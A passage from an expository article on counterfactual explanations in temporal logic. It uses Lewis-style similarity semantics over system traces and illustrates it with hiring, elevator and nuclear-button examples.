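# Counterfactual explanations of an agent's decisions with closest-trace semantics in temporal logic

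## Traces, temporal formulas and counterfactual conditionals

Suppose a rejected job applicant asks what would have had to be different for her to get the offer. A helpful reply would be a counterfactual conditional, such as "if you had applied in sales, you would have had an offer". The "if" part is called the antecedent and the "then" part the consequent. The antecedent is usually false, as it is here because she did not apply in sales, so we cannot check the conditional by looking up what happened. But if the employer's procedure is a system with a known set of possible runs, we can take the runs in which she applies in sales, keep those that differ least from what actually happened, and see whether she gets the offer in them.

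This way of answering draws on two theories. Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to describe how systems behave over time, provides the language for talking about runs. The idea of looking at the least different alternatives comes from philosophy, especially from David Lewis. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combined the two by treating the runs of a system as Lewis's possible worlds.

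### Transition models and traces

A transition model, or Kripke structure, consists of a finite set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and at least one possible successor for each state. Each state is labelled with the set of atomic propositions true in it. An atomic proposition is a basic fact, such as "offer", that either holds or does not. A run begins in a starting state and moves from each state to one of its successors. It never ends, because every state has a successor; a system that halts is modelled as repeating its last state forever. The trace of a run is the sequence of its states' labels, which gives the set of atomic propositions true at each time step, counting from 0.

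*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) gives an example of a hiring system, simplified here. In every round, an applicant applies with a job field (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender (m or f), while a recruiter picks a preferred field and a preferred gender. An offer follows if and only if both the field and the gender match. The applicant and recruiter choose at the same time, so the applicant cannot see the recruiter's preferences first, and no strategy guarantees her an offer, however many rounds there are. The rounds continue forever, so "the applicant" is in effect a stream of people applying to the same company.

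Each attribute value is its own atomic proposition. The applicant has a_acc, a_sales, a_it, a_m and a_f, the recruiter has r_acc, r_sales, r_it, r_m and r_f, and the eleventh proposition is "offer". Each side picks one field and one gender per round, so there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 states, and in 6 of them both sides pick the same field and gender. Any state can come first, and each state can be followed by any state, including itself.

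Suppose that in round 0 a woman applies in IT while the recruiter wants a woman for sales, and that in every later round a woman applies in sales and the recruiter's preference stays as it was. The trace is

t = {a_it, a_f, r_sales, r_f} ({a_sales, a_f, r_sales, r_f, offer})^ω

where the exponent ω (omega) means that the part in round brackets repeats without end. A trace like this, with a finite opening followed by a loop, is "lasso-shaped", and its advantage is that a computer can store it. Plenty of traces have no such shape. If offers come in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the gaps keep growing and no loop ever closes.

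### Formulas about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for the verification of computer programs. A formula is true or false at a given position of a given trace. An atomic proposition is true at position i if it belongs to the label there, and "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if and only if" (↔) work as they do in ordinary logic. The temporal operators connect position i with other positions on the same trace. Here they are with examples from the trace t:

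| Operator | True at position i when | Example on t |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at i + 1 | X offer is true at 0: the next round brings an offer |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at i or at some later position | F offer is true at 0 |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at i and at every later position | G r_sales is true at 0: the recruiter wants sales from now on |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to that point | (¬offer) U a_sales is true at 0: no offer until someone applies in sales |
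| Y φ (before) | φ holds at i − 1; always false at 0 | Y a_it is true at 1 and nowhere else |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ holds at i or earlier, and φ holds at every position after that point up to i | offer S a_it is true at 3: every round since the IT application has brought an offer |
| O φ (once) | φ holds at i or at some earlier position | O a_it is true everywhere: someone has applied in IT |
| H φ (historically) | φ holds at i and at every earlier position | H a_f is true everywhere: all applicants so far were women |

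Some of these operators are shorthand. F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F¬φ; once and historically are defined from since in the same way. Many presentations of LTL leave out the past operators, but Finkbeiner and Siber include them because what explains an event usually happened before it.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and a system satisfies a formula if all of its traces do. The trace t satisfies F offer, but the hiring system does not, because the applicant and recruiter may miss each other in every round. Operators can also be nested. G F offer means that there is always another offer to come, while F G offer means that from some round onwards there is an offer in every round.

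Formulas can describe the workings of a system as well as the properties one hopes it has. Finkbeiner and Siber do this for an elevator with three floors, where G((b ∧ u) → X m) means that whenever the elevator is at the bottom and moves up, it is on the middle floor one step later. The hiring system has no rule of that kind linking one round to the next. Apart from the requirement that each side picks one field and one gender, its only rule applies within a round:

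G(offer ↔ (((a_acc ∧ r_acc) ∨ (a_sales ∧ r_sales) ∨ (a_it ∧ r_it)) ∧ ((a_m ∧ r_m) ∨ (a_f ∧ r_f))))

### Two conditionals that do not work

The arrow in the elevator formula is the material conditional, so φ → ψ is false when φ is true and ψ is false, and true otherwise. In particular, any material conditional with a false antecedent is true. At position 0 of t the applicant applied in IT, so a_sales is false, and both a_sales → offer and a_sales → ¬offer are true. The conditional a_acc → offer is also true, although the recruiter did not want an accountant, so the arrow cannot be used to answer a question about what would have happened if the applicant had acted differently.

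The same problem arises for conditionals about the future. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1968) imagined a true-or-false opinion survey containing the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the Vietnam war. On the material reading, a respondent who is sure that China will stay out would have to answer "true" for that reason alone, even though it is a very bad reason to accept the statement.

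The strict conditional, "in all possible runs, if φ then ψ", is too strong to express the applicant's counterfactual, "if you had applied in sales, you would have had an offer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits Charles Sanders Peirce with first articulating this conditional in 1896. It is false here because in some runs she applies in sales but gets no offer, since the recruiter wants an accountant. But the counterfactual seems plainly right, given that the recruiter in fact wanted a woman for sales.

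Lewis (1973) argues in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*) that no restriction on runs, fixed in advance, can repair the strict conditional for all antecedents. Admitting only runs that agree with the actual one on, say, the recruiter's preferences and the applicant's gender might repair it for one antecedent, since applying in sales does bring the offer on those runs. But Lewis gives sequences of conditionals that can all be true together, even though each adds to the previous antecedent and reverses the consequent. If I had shirked my duty, no harm would have followed. If you and I had both shirked, harm would have followed. If we had both shirked but someone else had done much more than his share, no harm would have followed.

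A strict conditional cannot reproduce the pattern. Every world in which we both shirk is a world in which I shirk, so if no harm follows in any admitted world where I shirk, none follows in any admitted world where we both do. "If we had both shirked, harm would have followed" could then be true only if there were no admitted worlds where we both shirk. In that case, every conditional with the same antecedent would be true, including "If we had both shirked, no harm would have followed."

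The hiring system behaves the same way in round 0 of t. If the applicant had applied in sales, she would have had an offer. If she had applied in sales and the recruiter had wanted a man, she would not have had one. If the recruiter had wanted a man and a man had applied in sales, there would again have been an offer. The restriction suggested above holds the recruiter's preferences fixed, so it excludes every run in which the recruiter wants a man. This makes "if she had applied in sales and the recruiter had wanted a man, she would have had an offer" vacuously true.

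A counterfactual can become false when a condition is added to its antecedent, but it often stays true. For example, if flipping a switch would turn on the light, so would painting the switch red and then flipping it.

Defenders of the strict conditional reply that each new conditional in such a sequence brings further worlds into the conversation, so the restriction changes from one sentence to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an observation by the linguist Irene Heim that favours them. "If I were an Olympic athlete I would have won the race" can precede "if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg I would not have", but the pair sounds contradictory in the reverse order. Lewis had tried to rule out this reply by putting a whole sequence into a single sentence, reasoning that one sentence has one context. His example, which *PUC-Logic* (Fernandes, Haeusler and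 Pereira, 2014) reproduces, describes a party that would have been lively if Otto had come, dreary if Otto and Anna had come, and lively again if Waldo had come as well. Defenders of the strict conditional can answer that contexts also shift in mid-sentence, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

This matters much less for a formal system, because whoever builds the model fixes the comparison between runs beforehand, and there is no conversation to change it. But the semantics must still account for the reversals in the hiring system, and an operator with a fixed restriction cannot do so.

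### Spheres of similar worlds

In Lewis's "variably strict conditional", the range of relevant worlds depends on the antecedent and extends only as far from actuality as the antecedent requires. Lewis notes that it would be wrong to consider worlds with a different law of gravity when asking what would have happened if he had let go of his pen, but that such worlds must be included when asking what would happen if the planets travelled in spirals.

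Lewis thought it impossible to change the antecedent and hold everything else fixed. If we remove Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, we must also remove the orders of the day, the preparation of the boats and the splashing of the oars, or else change Caesar's character. The hiring system has the same problem. If we replace IT with sales in round 0 of t and leave everything else alone, including the absence of an offer, the result is not a trace of the system, because a matching pair always brings an offer. Something else has to change too, so we need a way to compare the remaining alternatives.

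Lewis pictured the comparison as nested spheres around the actual world. Each sphere is a set of worlds that are all more similar to the actual world than any world outside it. "If φ had held, ψ would have held" is true when some sphere contains at least one φ-world and every φ-world in that sphere is also a ψ-world. It is also true, as a limiting case, when no sphere contains a φ-world. "If φ had held, ψ might have held" is true when "If φ had held, ψ would have failed" is false. These definitions allow the reversals, because worlds in which only I shirk can lie in a small sphere while worlds in which we both shirk lie only in a larger one, and the outcomes in the two kinds of world need not agree.

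In Stalnaker's version, a selection function picks a single closest world where the antecedent holds, and the conditional is true if the consequent also holds there. Two worlds therefore cannot tie for closest, so if φ is possible, denying "if φ, then ψ would have held" is equivalent to asserting "if φ, then ψ would have failed".

Lewis thought ties were very likely. Suppose the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Both might have been French or both Italian, and it would be sheer luck if one of these were closer to the facts. The hiring system has a similar tie. The applicant's field could have matched the recruiter's in round 0 if the applicant had moved to sales or if the recruiter had moved to IT. Each is one change of mind, and there is no evident reason to prefer either. An explanation that named only one would omit half of what the applicant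 might want to know, which is a practical reason to follow Lewis in allowing ties.

### Joining the two logics

Lewis accepted that similarity is imprecise, and thought this an advantage because counterfactuals are imprecise too. He also granted that a counterfactual based on similarity "has no place in the language of the exact sciences". But two traces differ in specific propositions at specific positions, so one can define a similarity ordering on traces as exactly as any other part of the model. The ordering specifies when one trace is at least as close to the actual trace as another, though whether it is a good ordering remains a matter of judgement.

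*A Theory of Conditionals in the Context of Branching Time*, which Thomason and Gupta completed in 1978, develops Stalnaker's approach for a picture of time in which the past is a single line and the future a tree of possibilities. In LTL, the alternatives to a trace are other whole traces rather than branches of a tree, and they may differ from it in the past as well as in the future. When Finkbeiner and Siber published their extension of Lewis's logic to temporal reasoning in 2023, they knew of no earlier one.

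In that first logic, a counterfactual could have temporal formulas as its antecedent and consequent, but it could not appear inside a temporal formula. Finkbeiner and Siber's 2025 logic, YLTL (the Y stands for "why"), removes this restriction and adds an operator for what an agent knows. A specification can then place a counterfactual under "always", for example to require that in every round where a hiring system makes no offer, some other choice of attributes would have led to one.

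## How the counterfactual operator is evaluated on traces

To decide which of two alternatives is closer to the actual trace, Finkbeiner and Siber compare the changes that lead from the actual trace to each. We first choose a set A of atomic propositions whose changes count. In the hiring system, A contains the applicant's five attribute propositions and the recruiter's five. It leaves out "offer", so an alternative does not count as more distant merely because its outcome is different. For two traces t and t′, let D(t, t′) be the set of all pairs (p, n) such that p is in A and exactly one of the two traces has p at position n. Then t₁ is at least as close to t as t₂ if every change in t₁ is also a change in t₂:

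t₁ ≤ₜ t₂ if and only if D(t, t₁) ⊆ D(t, t₂)

Under the subset ordering, t₁ is strictly closer than t₂ to the actual trace t if the set of changes D(t, t₁) is a proper subset of D(t, t₂). If the two sets are equal, the traces tie. If each set contains a change that the other lacks, the traces are incomparable, which cannot happen with Lewis's nested spheres. The actual trace is at least as close to itself as any other trace is, since D(t, t) is empty.

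### Lewis's clauses

We write φ □→ ψ for "if φ had held, ψ would have held". It is true at position i of t if at least one of these conditions is met:

1. No accessible trace satisfies φ at i.
2. Some accessible trace t₁ satisfies φ at i, and every trace t₂ ≤ₜ t₁ that satisfies φ at i also satisfies ψ at i.

A trace is accessible if the ordering includes it as an alternative. With the subset ordering above, every trace of the system is accessible, but a modeller can make some inaccessible by leaving them out of the ordering. Condition 2 restates the sphere definition in new notation, with the traces at least as close as t₁ forming a sphere just large enough to include a φ-trace.

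We write φ ◇→ ψ for "if φ had held, ψ might have held". It is true at position i of t if both of these conditions are met:

1. Some accessible trace satisfies φ at i.
2. For every accessible trace t₁ that satisfies φ at i, there is a trace t₂ ≤ₜ t₁ that satisfies both φ and ψ at i.

As with the spheres, φ ◇→ ψ is equivalent to ¬(φ □→ ¬ψ), so the two operators are duals. Suppose φ □→ ¬ψ is false. Then its condition 1 fails, so there is a φ-trace. Its condition 2 also fails, so for every φ-trace t₁ there is a trace at least as close where φ and ψ both hold, which is the "might" clause.

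Finkbeiner and Siber's 2023 paper has a slip in its printed definition of "might", which requires trace t₁ instead of t₂ to satisfy φ and ψ. Every φ-trace would then have to satisfy ψ, however distant it was, and "might" would be stronger than "would". Their 2025 paper avoids the problem by defining "might" through its duality with "would".

When the antecedent is impossible, every "would" conditional is true and every "might" conditional is false. In the hiring system, nobody can apply in both sales and IT in the same round, so "if she had applied in both, she would have had an offer" and "if she had applied in both, she would not have had an offer" are both true. Someone who uses "would" conditionals as explanations therefore needs to check separately that the antecedent is possible.

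The clauses compare whole traces but evaluate φ and ψ at the same position i on each. An alternative can differ from t before i as well as after it. For example, in round 3 of the trace t from the hiring example, the antecedent "nobody has ever applied in IT" leads to traces that differ from t only in round 0.

### The rejected applicant

We can now evaluate a_sales □→ offer at position 0 of t, where a woman applied in IT but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales.

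The antecedent is possible, so condition 1 does not apply. In any trace where the applicant chooses sales in round 0, a_sales is true and a_it is false in that round, because she can apply in only one field. Let t₁ be the trace with only these two changes. It begins with {a_sales, a_f, r_sales, r_f, offer}. Since the hiring system allows any sequence of states, t₁ is one of its traces.

Every other trace with a_sales in round 0 contains the same two changes and at least one more, so t₁ is the only closest trace. An offer occurs in round 0 of t₁, so the conditional is true. The label "offer" also differs between t and t₁, but it is not in A, so it does not add to the distance.

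In some traces, she applies in sales and the recruiter wants an accountant. These traces refute the strict conditional but not the counterfactual, because each has the two changes of t₁ as well as changes to r_sales and r_acc, and so is strictly more distant than t₁. If the recruiter had actually wanted an accountant in round 0, the closest trace with a_sales would have kept that preference, and the counterfactual would have been false.

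If there is a unique closest trace, "would" and "might" counterfactuals have the same truth value, and checking that trace is enough to evaluate them. Lewis's longer clauses are needed when there is no closest trace.

### Endless chains of closer traces

The limit assumption says that closest antecedent traces exist. It is easy to violate in temporal logic. Finkbeiner and Siber take a system whose traces are all possible sequences over a single proposition p, and let p hold at every position of the actual trace. The antecedent is ¬G F p, "p holds only finitely often". These traces all satisfy it:

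{}^ω, {p}{}^ω, {p}{p}{}^ω, {p}{p}{p}{}^ω, …

In each trace, p holds for one step longer than in the one before, so its changes are a proper subset of the earlier trace's changes, which makes it strictly closer to the actual trace. The chain has no end, and no trace outside it is closest either, because a trace where p holds only finitely often lacks p at infinitely many positions. Restoring p at one of them gives a closer trace where p still holds only finitely often.

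The antecedent "p holds only finitely often" has no closest traces, so if we defined "would" as "ψ holds on all closest φ-traces", every conditional with this antecedent would be true. Lewis's condition 2 avoids this by requiring only a threshold trace, which is a φ-trace such that ψ holds on every φ-trace at least as close. The conditional "if p had held only finitely often, p would have held at position 0" is true under this condition, with {p}{}^ω as a threshold, because every trace at least as close agrees with the actual one at position 0 and so has p there. With the consequent "p never holds", the conditional is false, because for any proposed threshold we can find a closer antecedent trace that keeps p for a while.

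The same thing happens in the hiring system. On t there is an offer in every round after round 0. If the offers had permanently stopped at some point, there would still have been one in round 1,000, because we can choose a threshold trace that follows t through round 1,000 and on which the applicant applies in IT in every later round. The same holds for every other round after round 0. These conditionals are all true, but together their consequents imply that the offers never stop, which contradicts the antecedent they share.

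This is a drawback of doing without the limit assumption, as Lewis (1981) acknowledged in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*. When there is no closest world, his clause can imply that infinitely many things would each have been true under some possible supposition even though, contrary to what one would expect, they could not all be true together. The philosophers John Pollock and Hans Hertzberger considered this decisive and preferred to require closest worlds.

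Lewis replied that the limit assumption tends to conflict with any account of where the ordering comes from. The assumption can fail even if every respect of similarity is all-or-nothing and nobody weighs one respect against another. His example uses infinitely many independent facts about the actual world and the antecedent "infinitely many of these facts fail to hold". Restoring one lost fact to any world that satisfies the antecedent gives a closer world that still satisfies it, so none is closest. If the nth fact is "p holds at position n", the ordering in this example is the subset ordering on traces.

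To obtain closest traces, one has to ignore some differences, for example by counting changes instead of comparing sets. All traces where p holds only finitely often would then tie as closest, because each is infinitely many changes away from {p}^ω. Finkbeiner and Siber point out that an earlier definition of temporal causes, by Norine Coenen and colleagues, used a modified ordering with the same effect. But the tie includes {}^ω, so it is no longer true that p would have held at position 0. In the hiring system, counting would likewise make a trace with no offers as close as one where the offers stop after round 1,000. This seems worse than the result Pollock and Hertzberger objected to, at least for someone who wants explanations that change as little as possible.

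### Incomparable traces

Lewis's clauses were designed for total orderings, where any two worlds are comparable, and they go wrong on the subset ordering. Finkbeiner and Siber show this with two propositions, p and q, and an actual trace where neither ever holds. The conditional is "if p or q held now, p would hold". There are two closest antecedent traces:

ρ = {p}{}^ω and σ = {q}{}^ω

Neither set of changes includes the other. The conditional should be false, since p fails on σ. But Lewis's condition 2 requires only one suitable t₁, and ρ is suitable because no other antecedent trace is at least as close. Under this condition, the conditional is therefore true, and so is "If p or q held now, p would not hold", with σ as t₁.

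The "might" clause errs in the opposite direction. It makes "If p or q held now, p might hold" false, although ρ should make it true. The clause requires a p-trace at least as close as every antecedent trace, and no p-trace is at least as close as σ. As a result, "would" is true and "might" is false for the same consequent and the same possible antecedent.

The hiring system has this problem too. Suppose the applicant's and recruiter's fields had matched in round 0 of t. The applicant moving to sales and the recruiter moving to IT tied when we counted changes of mind, but they are incomparable under the subset ordering. Both could also move to accounting. Although two people then change their minds, the resulting trace is also closest, because its changes include a_acc and r_acc but neither a_sales nor r_it, so they contain neither of the other two sets of changes.

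The applicant gets an offer in all three traces, so "if the fields had matched, she would have had an offer" is true, as it should be. But Lewis's clause also makes it true that if the fields had matched, she would have applied in sales. An applicant who heard only this would think that only a change on her side could have resolved the mismatch.

Finkbeiner and Siber add two operators that handle incomparable traces. "Universal Would" is true if, for every accessible φ-trace t₁, there is a φ-trace t₂ ≤ₜ t₁ such that every φ-trace t₃ ≤ₜ t₂ satisfies ψ. Every accessible φ-trace must therefore have a threshold t₂ at least as close as itself, so a single threshold somewhere in the ordering is no longer enough. If there are no accessible φ-traces, the operator is vacuously true. Its dual, "Existential Might", is true if there is an accessible φ-trace t₁ such that, for every φ-trace t₂ ≤ₜ t₁, there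 is a trace t₃ ≤ₜ t₂ where φ and ψ both hold.

In the example with p and q, Universal Would fails at σ and Existential Might succeeds at ρ, so both verdicts are now right.

Finkbeiner and Siber's elevator gives a case with infinitely many closest traces. The elevator has a bottom, a middle and a top floor, starts at the bottom, and moves up or down at each step. Moving down from the bottom floor or up from the top floor leaves it where it is. On the actual trace it alternates forever, moving up at even steps and down at odd ones:

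t = ({b, u}{m, d})^ω

The ordering depends only on the actions u and d. Suppose the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row. The smallest change that achieves this is to turn one downward move, at any odd step, into an upward one. If we change step 1, the elevator is at the top at step 2. If we change step 3, it is still at the bottom at step 2 and reaches the top at step 4. Whichever step we change, it eventually reaches the top.

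| Operator | "If p or q held now, p would (or might) hold" | "If it had ever moved up twice in a row, it would (or might) have been at the top at step 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Would (□→) | true | true |
| Universal Would | false | false |
| Might (◇→) | false | false |
| Existential Might | true | true |

The new operators give the intended results in both columns, while Lewis's operators give the opposite results. For "it would have reached the top at some point", the conditional is true under both Would and Universal Would.

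On total orderings, the new operators coincide with Lewis's. If Universal Would is true and there is at least one φ-trace, then there is a threshold for that trace, and this threshold satisfies Lewis's clause. Conversely, suppose Lewis's clause holds with threshold s, and take any φ-trace h. Since the ordering is total, either s is at least as close as h or h is at least as close as s. In the first case, s is a threshold for h. In the second, every φ-trace at least as close as h is also at least as close as s and therefore satisfies ψ, so h is its own threshold. The "might" operators also coincide, because each is the dual of a "would" operator. This argument fails for ρ and σ because neither is at least as close as the other.

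### Partial orderings before temporal logic

Philosophers had already encountered the problem of incomparable worlds. In 1976, Pollock allowed partial orderings because he thought no total ordering could give the right verdicts on a small set of English counterfactuals. Lewis was not convinced, because the antecedents of Pollock's sentences seemed to contain an "or", and such sentences behave oddly in English for reasons that may have nothing to do with incomparability. The example with p and q also has an "or" in its antecedent, but Lewis's objection does not apply to it because "or" has a fixed meaning in a formal language. The objection does not apply to the elevator example either, since that example contains no "or".

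Lewis thought a better argument for partial orderings was that a total ordering would have to settle a vast number of comparisons that never matter to anyone, and it is hard to believe that ordinary speakers have settled them. But he added that one can accept this and still believe in total orderings, because speakers may never have decided which total ordering is right. A counterfactual is then definitely true if it is true on every total ordering that fills in the missing comparisons. Lewis proved that with finitely many worlds, the definitely true counterfactuals are exactly those that are true on the partial ordering. In the example with p and q, "p would hold" is true if we rank ρ first but not if we rank σ first, so it is not definitely true.

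The equivalence fails when there are infinitely many worlds. Lewis's counterexample has one antecedent world for each integer, and the consequent is true only at the even-numbered worlds. The partial ordering makes each even-numbered world closer than the odd-numbered world just above it, and makes no other comparisons. The closest antecedent worlds are then the even-numbered ones, so the counterfactual is true. But we can fill in the missing comparisons by ranking all the worlds in integer order, with lower numbers closer. Odd and even worlds then alternate endlessly, so there is no point below which the consequent holds at every world, and the counterfactual is false. Temporal systems usually have infinitely many traces, so a modeller cannot assume that a partial ordering gives the same result as one whose missing comparisons are merely undecided.

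For the infinite case, Lewis proposed a new truth condition that requires neither total orderings nor closest worlds. For every antecedent world h, there must be an antecedent world j, at least as close as h, such that the consequent holds at every antecedent world at least as close as j. This is the same operator as Universal Would, which Finkbeiner and Siber presented as their own proposal 42 years later. Lewis also proved that the condition reduces to his earlier clause when the ordering is total, and to "the consequent holds at all closest antecedent worlds" under the limit assumption. The 2023 paper does not cite Lewis's article. It adds the application to traces, the minimal operators, and a proof that the resulting logic is decidable.

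Lewis wrote the article mainly to compare orderings with premise semantics, an approach developed by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Premise semantics starts from a set of facts about the actual world and keeps as many as are consistent with the antecedent. There may be several ways to do this, and the counterfactual is true if, in every case, the antecedent and the remaining facts together imply the consequent. Lewis showed that every set of premises yields a partial ordering that makes the same counterfactuals true, and that every partial ordering can arise in this way. In this ordering, one world is closer than another if it preserves all the premises that the other preserves and at least one more.

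For the subset ordering, the premises are the facts of the form "p has the same value at position n as it has on t", one for each tracked proposition and each position. (Including traces that change every tracked fact requires adding a trivial premise.) Closest traces preserve as many of these facts as the antecedent permits. Both sides moving to accounting was therefore a closest alternative, because "the applicant does not apply in sales" and "the recruiter does not want IT" are separate premises and only that alternative preserves both.

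Incomparability also complicates the limit assumption. Kaufmann (2017), in *The Limit Assumption*, argues that there is no single correct version of it, because the right one depends on the structure of the model and the kind of necessity in question. For example, suppose p always holds and q never holds on the actual trace, and the antecedent is "q holds now, or p holds only finitely often". The only closest antecedent trace adds q at position 0 and changes nothing else. The simpler definition, which checks only the closest traces, would therefore conclude that q would hold now. But there is also an endless chain of antecedent traces that never have q, each keeping p longer than the one before, and these make Universal Would false. The simpler definition is safe only if every antecedent trace has a closest antecedent trace at least as close to the actual trace as itself.

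Even Lewis's 1981 condition may not be the last word. Swanson, in *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics*, argues that it gives the wrong result in some cases that combine incomparability with an endless chain. His examples concern what a couple ought to do if they value every additional child, but we can build the same structure from traces. Let p and q both hold at every position of the actual trace. The antecedent says that p holds for some finite number of steps and never again, and that q never holds, except possibly at the step where p first fails:

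(p ∧ ¬q) U (G ¬p ∧ X G ¬q)

The antecedent traces without any q form an endless chain of traces ever closer to the actual one, because p can always last one step longer. But each of them also becomes closer if we add q at the one step where the antecedent permits it. The result is a closest trace, because making p last longer would mean giving up q at that step. So for every antecedent trace, there is a closest trace that contains q and is at least as close to the actual one, and Universal Would makes it true that q would have held at some point. Swanson objects to verdicts of this kind because one can also keep getting closer to actuality forever without q.

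Swanson instead considers chains of antecedent worlds that are as long as possible, meaning that no further antecedent world is comparable to all their members. Each such chain must contain a world after which all closer antecedent worlds satisfy the consequent. The chain without q has no such member, so the conditional becomes false. Swanson proves that his condition is at least as strict as Lewis's, and that the two disagree only if each member of some endless chain is less close than some world outside the chain. He concedes that ordinary counterfactuals may never have this structure. One could also defend Lewis's verdict by arguing that every trace without q contains a change that the antecedent did not call for. The dispute makes no difference to explanations of finite choices, such as a single job application.

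### Weakest antecedents

A counterfactual can be true even when its antecedent includes more than it needs to. In the elevator example, the elevator moves up at step 0 and down at step 1 on the actual trace. "If it had moved up at steps 0 and 1, it would have been at the top at step 2" is true, but so is "if it had moved up at step 1, it would have been at the top at step 2". The longer antecedent includes the move up at step 0, which the elevator made anyway.

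Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define a minimal version of each of the four operators. The minimal version is true if the ordinary conditional is true and would not be true with any strictly weaker antecedent. An antecedent φ′ is strictly weaker than φ if φ implies φ′ but φ′ does not imply φ. A minimal antecedent covers as many traces as possible. It is minimal in the sense that the more traces it covers, the less we may have to change to reach one of them.

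With Universal Would, "it moves up at step 1" is a weakest antecedent on the elevator's runs. Any weaker antecedent would admit some trace s where the elevator moves down at step 1. Every trace at least as close as s also has it moving down at step 1, as it does on the actual trace. From the middle floor or below, it cannot then be at the top at step 2, so there is no threshold for s. Finkbeiner and Siber write the weakest antecedent as "it moves up at step 1 or is at the top at step 2", but the second part adds nothing on the elevator's runs, because the elevator cannot get to the top by step 2 without moving up at step 1.

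Minimality is far less useful with Lewis's original "would". Once the antecedent includes the trace that changes only step 1, we can add any other trace except the actual one, and the conditional stays true because Lewis's clause requires only one threshold. The weakest antecedent is therefore "something differs from what actually happened", which explains nothing. Existential Might has a similar weakness because it requires only one closest trace that satisfies the consequent.

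The definition refers to all possible antecedents, of which there are infinitely many, but Finkbeiner and Siber show that it is enough to search for traces. If an antecedent is not the weakest, it leaves out traces that it could include without making the conditional false. These traces either are farther away than the closest traces already included or satisfy the consequent. A formula that quantifies over traces can express that no such trace exists, so a computer can check the minimal operators as well.

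All eight operators belong to the logic of the 2023 paper, QPTLcf. Its antecedents and consequents are formulas of quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), which extends LTL with the quantifiers "there is a way of placing q along the trace" and "for every way of placing q along the trace". This allows some counting. For example, LTL cannot express "b holds at some odd position", but QPTL can do so with an auxiliary proposition q that alternates between false and true:

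∃q. (¬q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ F(q ∧ b))

QPTLcf formulas can combine counterfactuals with "not" and "and" but cannot place one counterfactual inside another.

YLTL, the logic of 2025, keeps Would, Universal Would and their duals but has no minimal operators. When the antecedent is a combination of two attributes, though, Finkbeiner and Siber can require that neither attribute is sufficient by itself:

((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer) ∧ ¬(α ◇→ offer) ∧ ¬(β ◇→ offer)

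In round 0 of the hiring example, let α be "applies in sales" and β be "is a woman". The two attributes together would lead to an offer, but so would applying in sales alone, because the applicant was already a woman. The formula is therefore false, and "if you had applied in sales and been a woman" is not a minimal explanation. It would also mislead her by suggesting that her gender was part of the problem.

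## The similarity ordering as an agent's causal model

"If you had applied in sales, you would have had an offer" is true on the trace t because the modeller chose in advance to count changes to the ten attribute propositions and ignore changes to "offer". With a different choice, the same conditional can be false on t. Most of the orderings below leave some traces incomparable, so from here on "would" stands for Universal Would and "might" for Existential Might.

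### What counts as a change

In round 0 of t, a woman applied in IT while the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If we add "offer" to the set A of tracked propositions, the trace on which she applies in sales and gets the offer is still a closest trace, but so are four others on which she applies in sales and gets nothing. On these, the recruiter wants an accountant, someone for IT, or a man, or the applicant is a man. Each of the four contains changes that the offer trace lacks but leaves "offer" unchanged, so neither it nor the offer trace is closer than the other. As a result, it is no longer true that she would have had an offer if she had applied in sales, and it becomes true that the recruiter might have wanted a man. This happens because her rejection is now among the facts to preserve, so a trace can stay close by preserving it while changing facts unrelated to her choice.

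The conditional also gets the wrong truth value if A contains too few propositions. Suppose A contains only the applicant's five attributes. Changes to the recruiter's preferences then don't add to a trace's distance from t, so every trace on which she applies in sales in round 0 and the applicants otherwise choose as they do on t ties for closest, whatever the recruiter's preferences. On many of these traces she gets no offer, so the conditional is false again. Leaving a proposition out of A lets it vary freely instead of holding it fixed.

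A reasonable rule is therefore to track only what the model does not determine. For a system that receives inputs from its environment and computes outputs, this means tracking the inputs. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) allow orderings over all the propositions, but say they are usually interested in the similarity of the input sequences.

The rule needs a further step if the same inputs can lead to different outputs. An ordering on inputs alone then treats traces with other outcomes as being as close as the actual one, so even "if she had done what she did, the outcome would have been what it was" can be false. Carelli and colleagues deal with this by defining a cause so that its effect must occur on every trace with the actual inputs. Under this definition, an effect that depended partly on luck has no cause. A modeller who wants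 to hold chance events fixed can instead give each one its own proposition and track it.

No rule of this kind is right for every purpose. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, by Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, describes three components that share a battery and may together draw at most 31 units of energy per step. At one step, component 1 draws its permitted 6 units and component 2 draws 20 instead of 12. Component 3 should then cut its use from 7 units to 1, but it stays at 7, so the total is 33. Correct behaviour by either component 2 or component 3 would have prevented the excess. But if we correct component 2, component 3 receives different inputs, and a single observed trace does not show how a faulty component would have responded to them. We therefore have to choose a rule for filling in its behaviour. Dimitrova and colleagues argue that assigning liability calls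 for a conservative rule, which identifies a culprit only with high confidence, while an engineer looking for bugs can use a less conservative one.

### Fine's objection

In a 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection that depends on the same choice. Suppose there never is a nuclear holocaust. It still seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been one. But a world where he presses it and a small fault stops the missiles is much more like the actual world than a world in ruins. If the closest worlds are the most similar ones, the counterfactual is false. In Bennett's version of the story, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, the fault is in the wire.

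We can reproduce the case with two inputs and one output. Input i presses the button, input g cuts the wire for one step, and output e is an error that never stops once it has begun:

¬e ∧ G(X e ↔ (e ∨ (i ∧ ¬g)))

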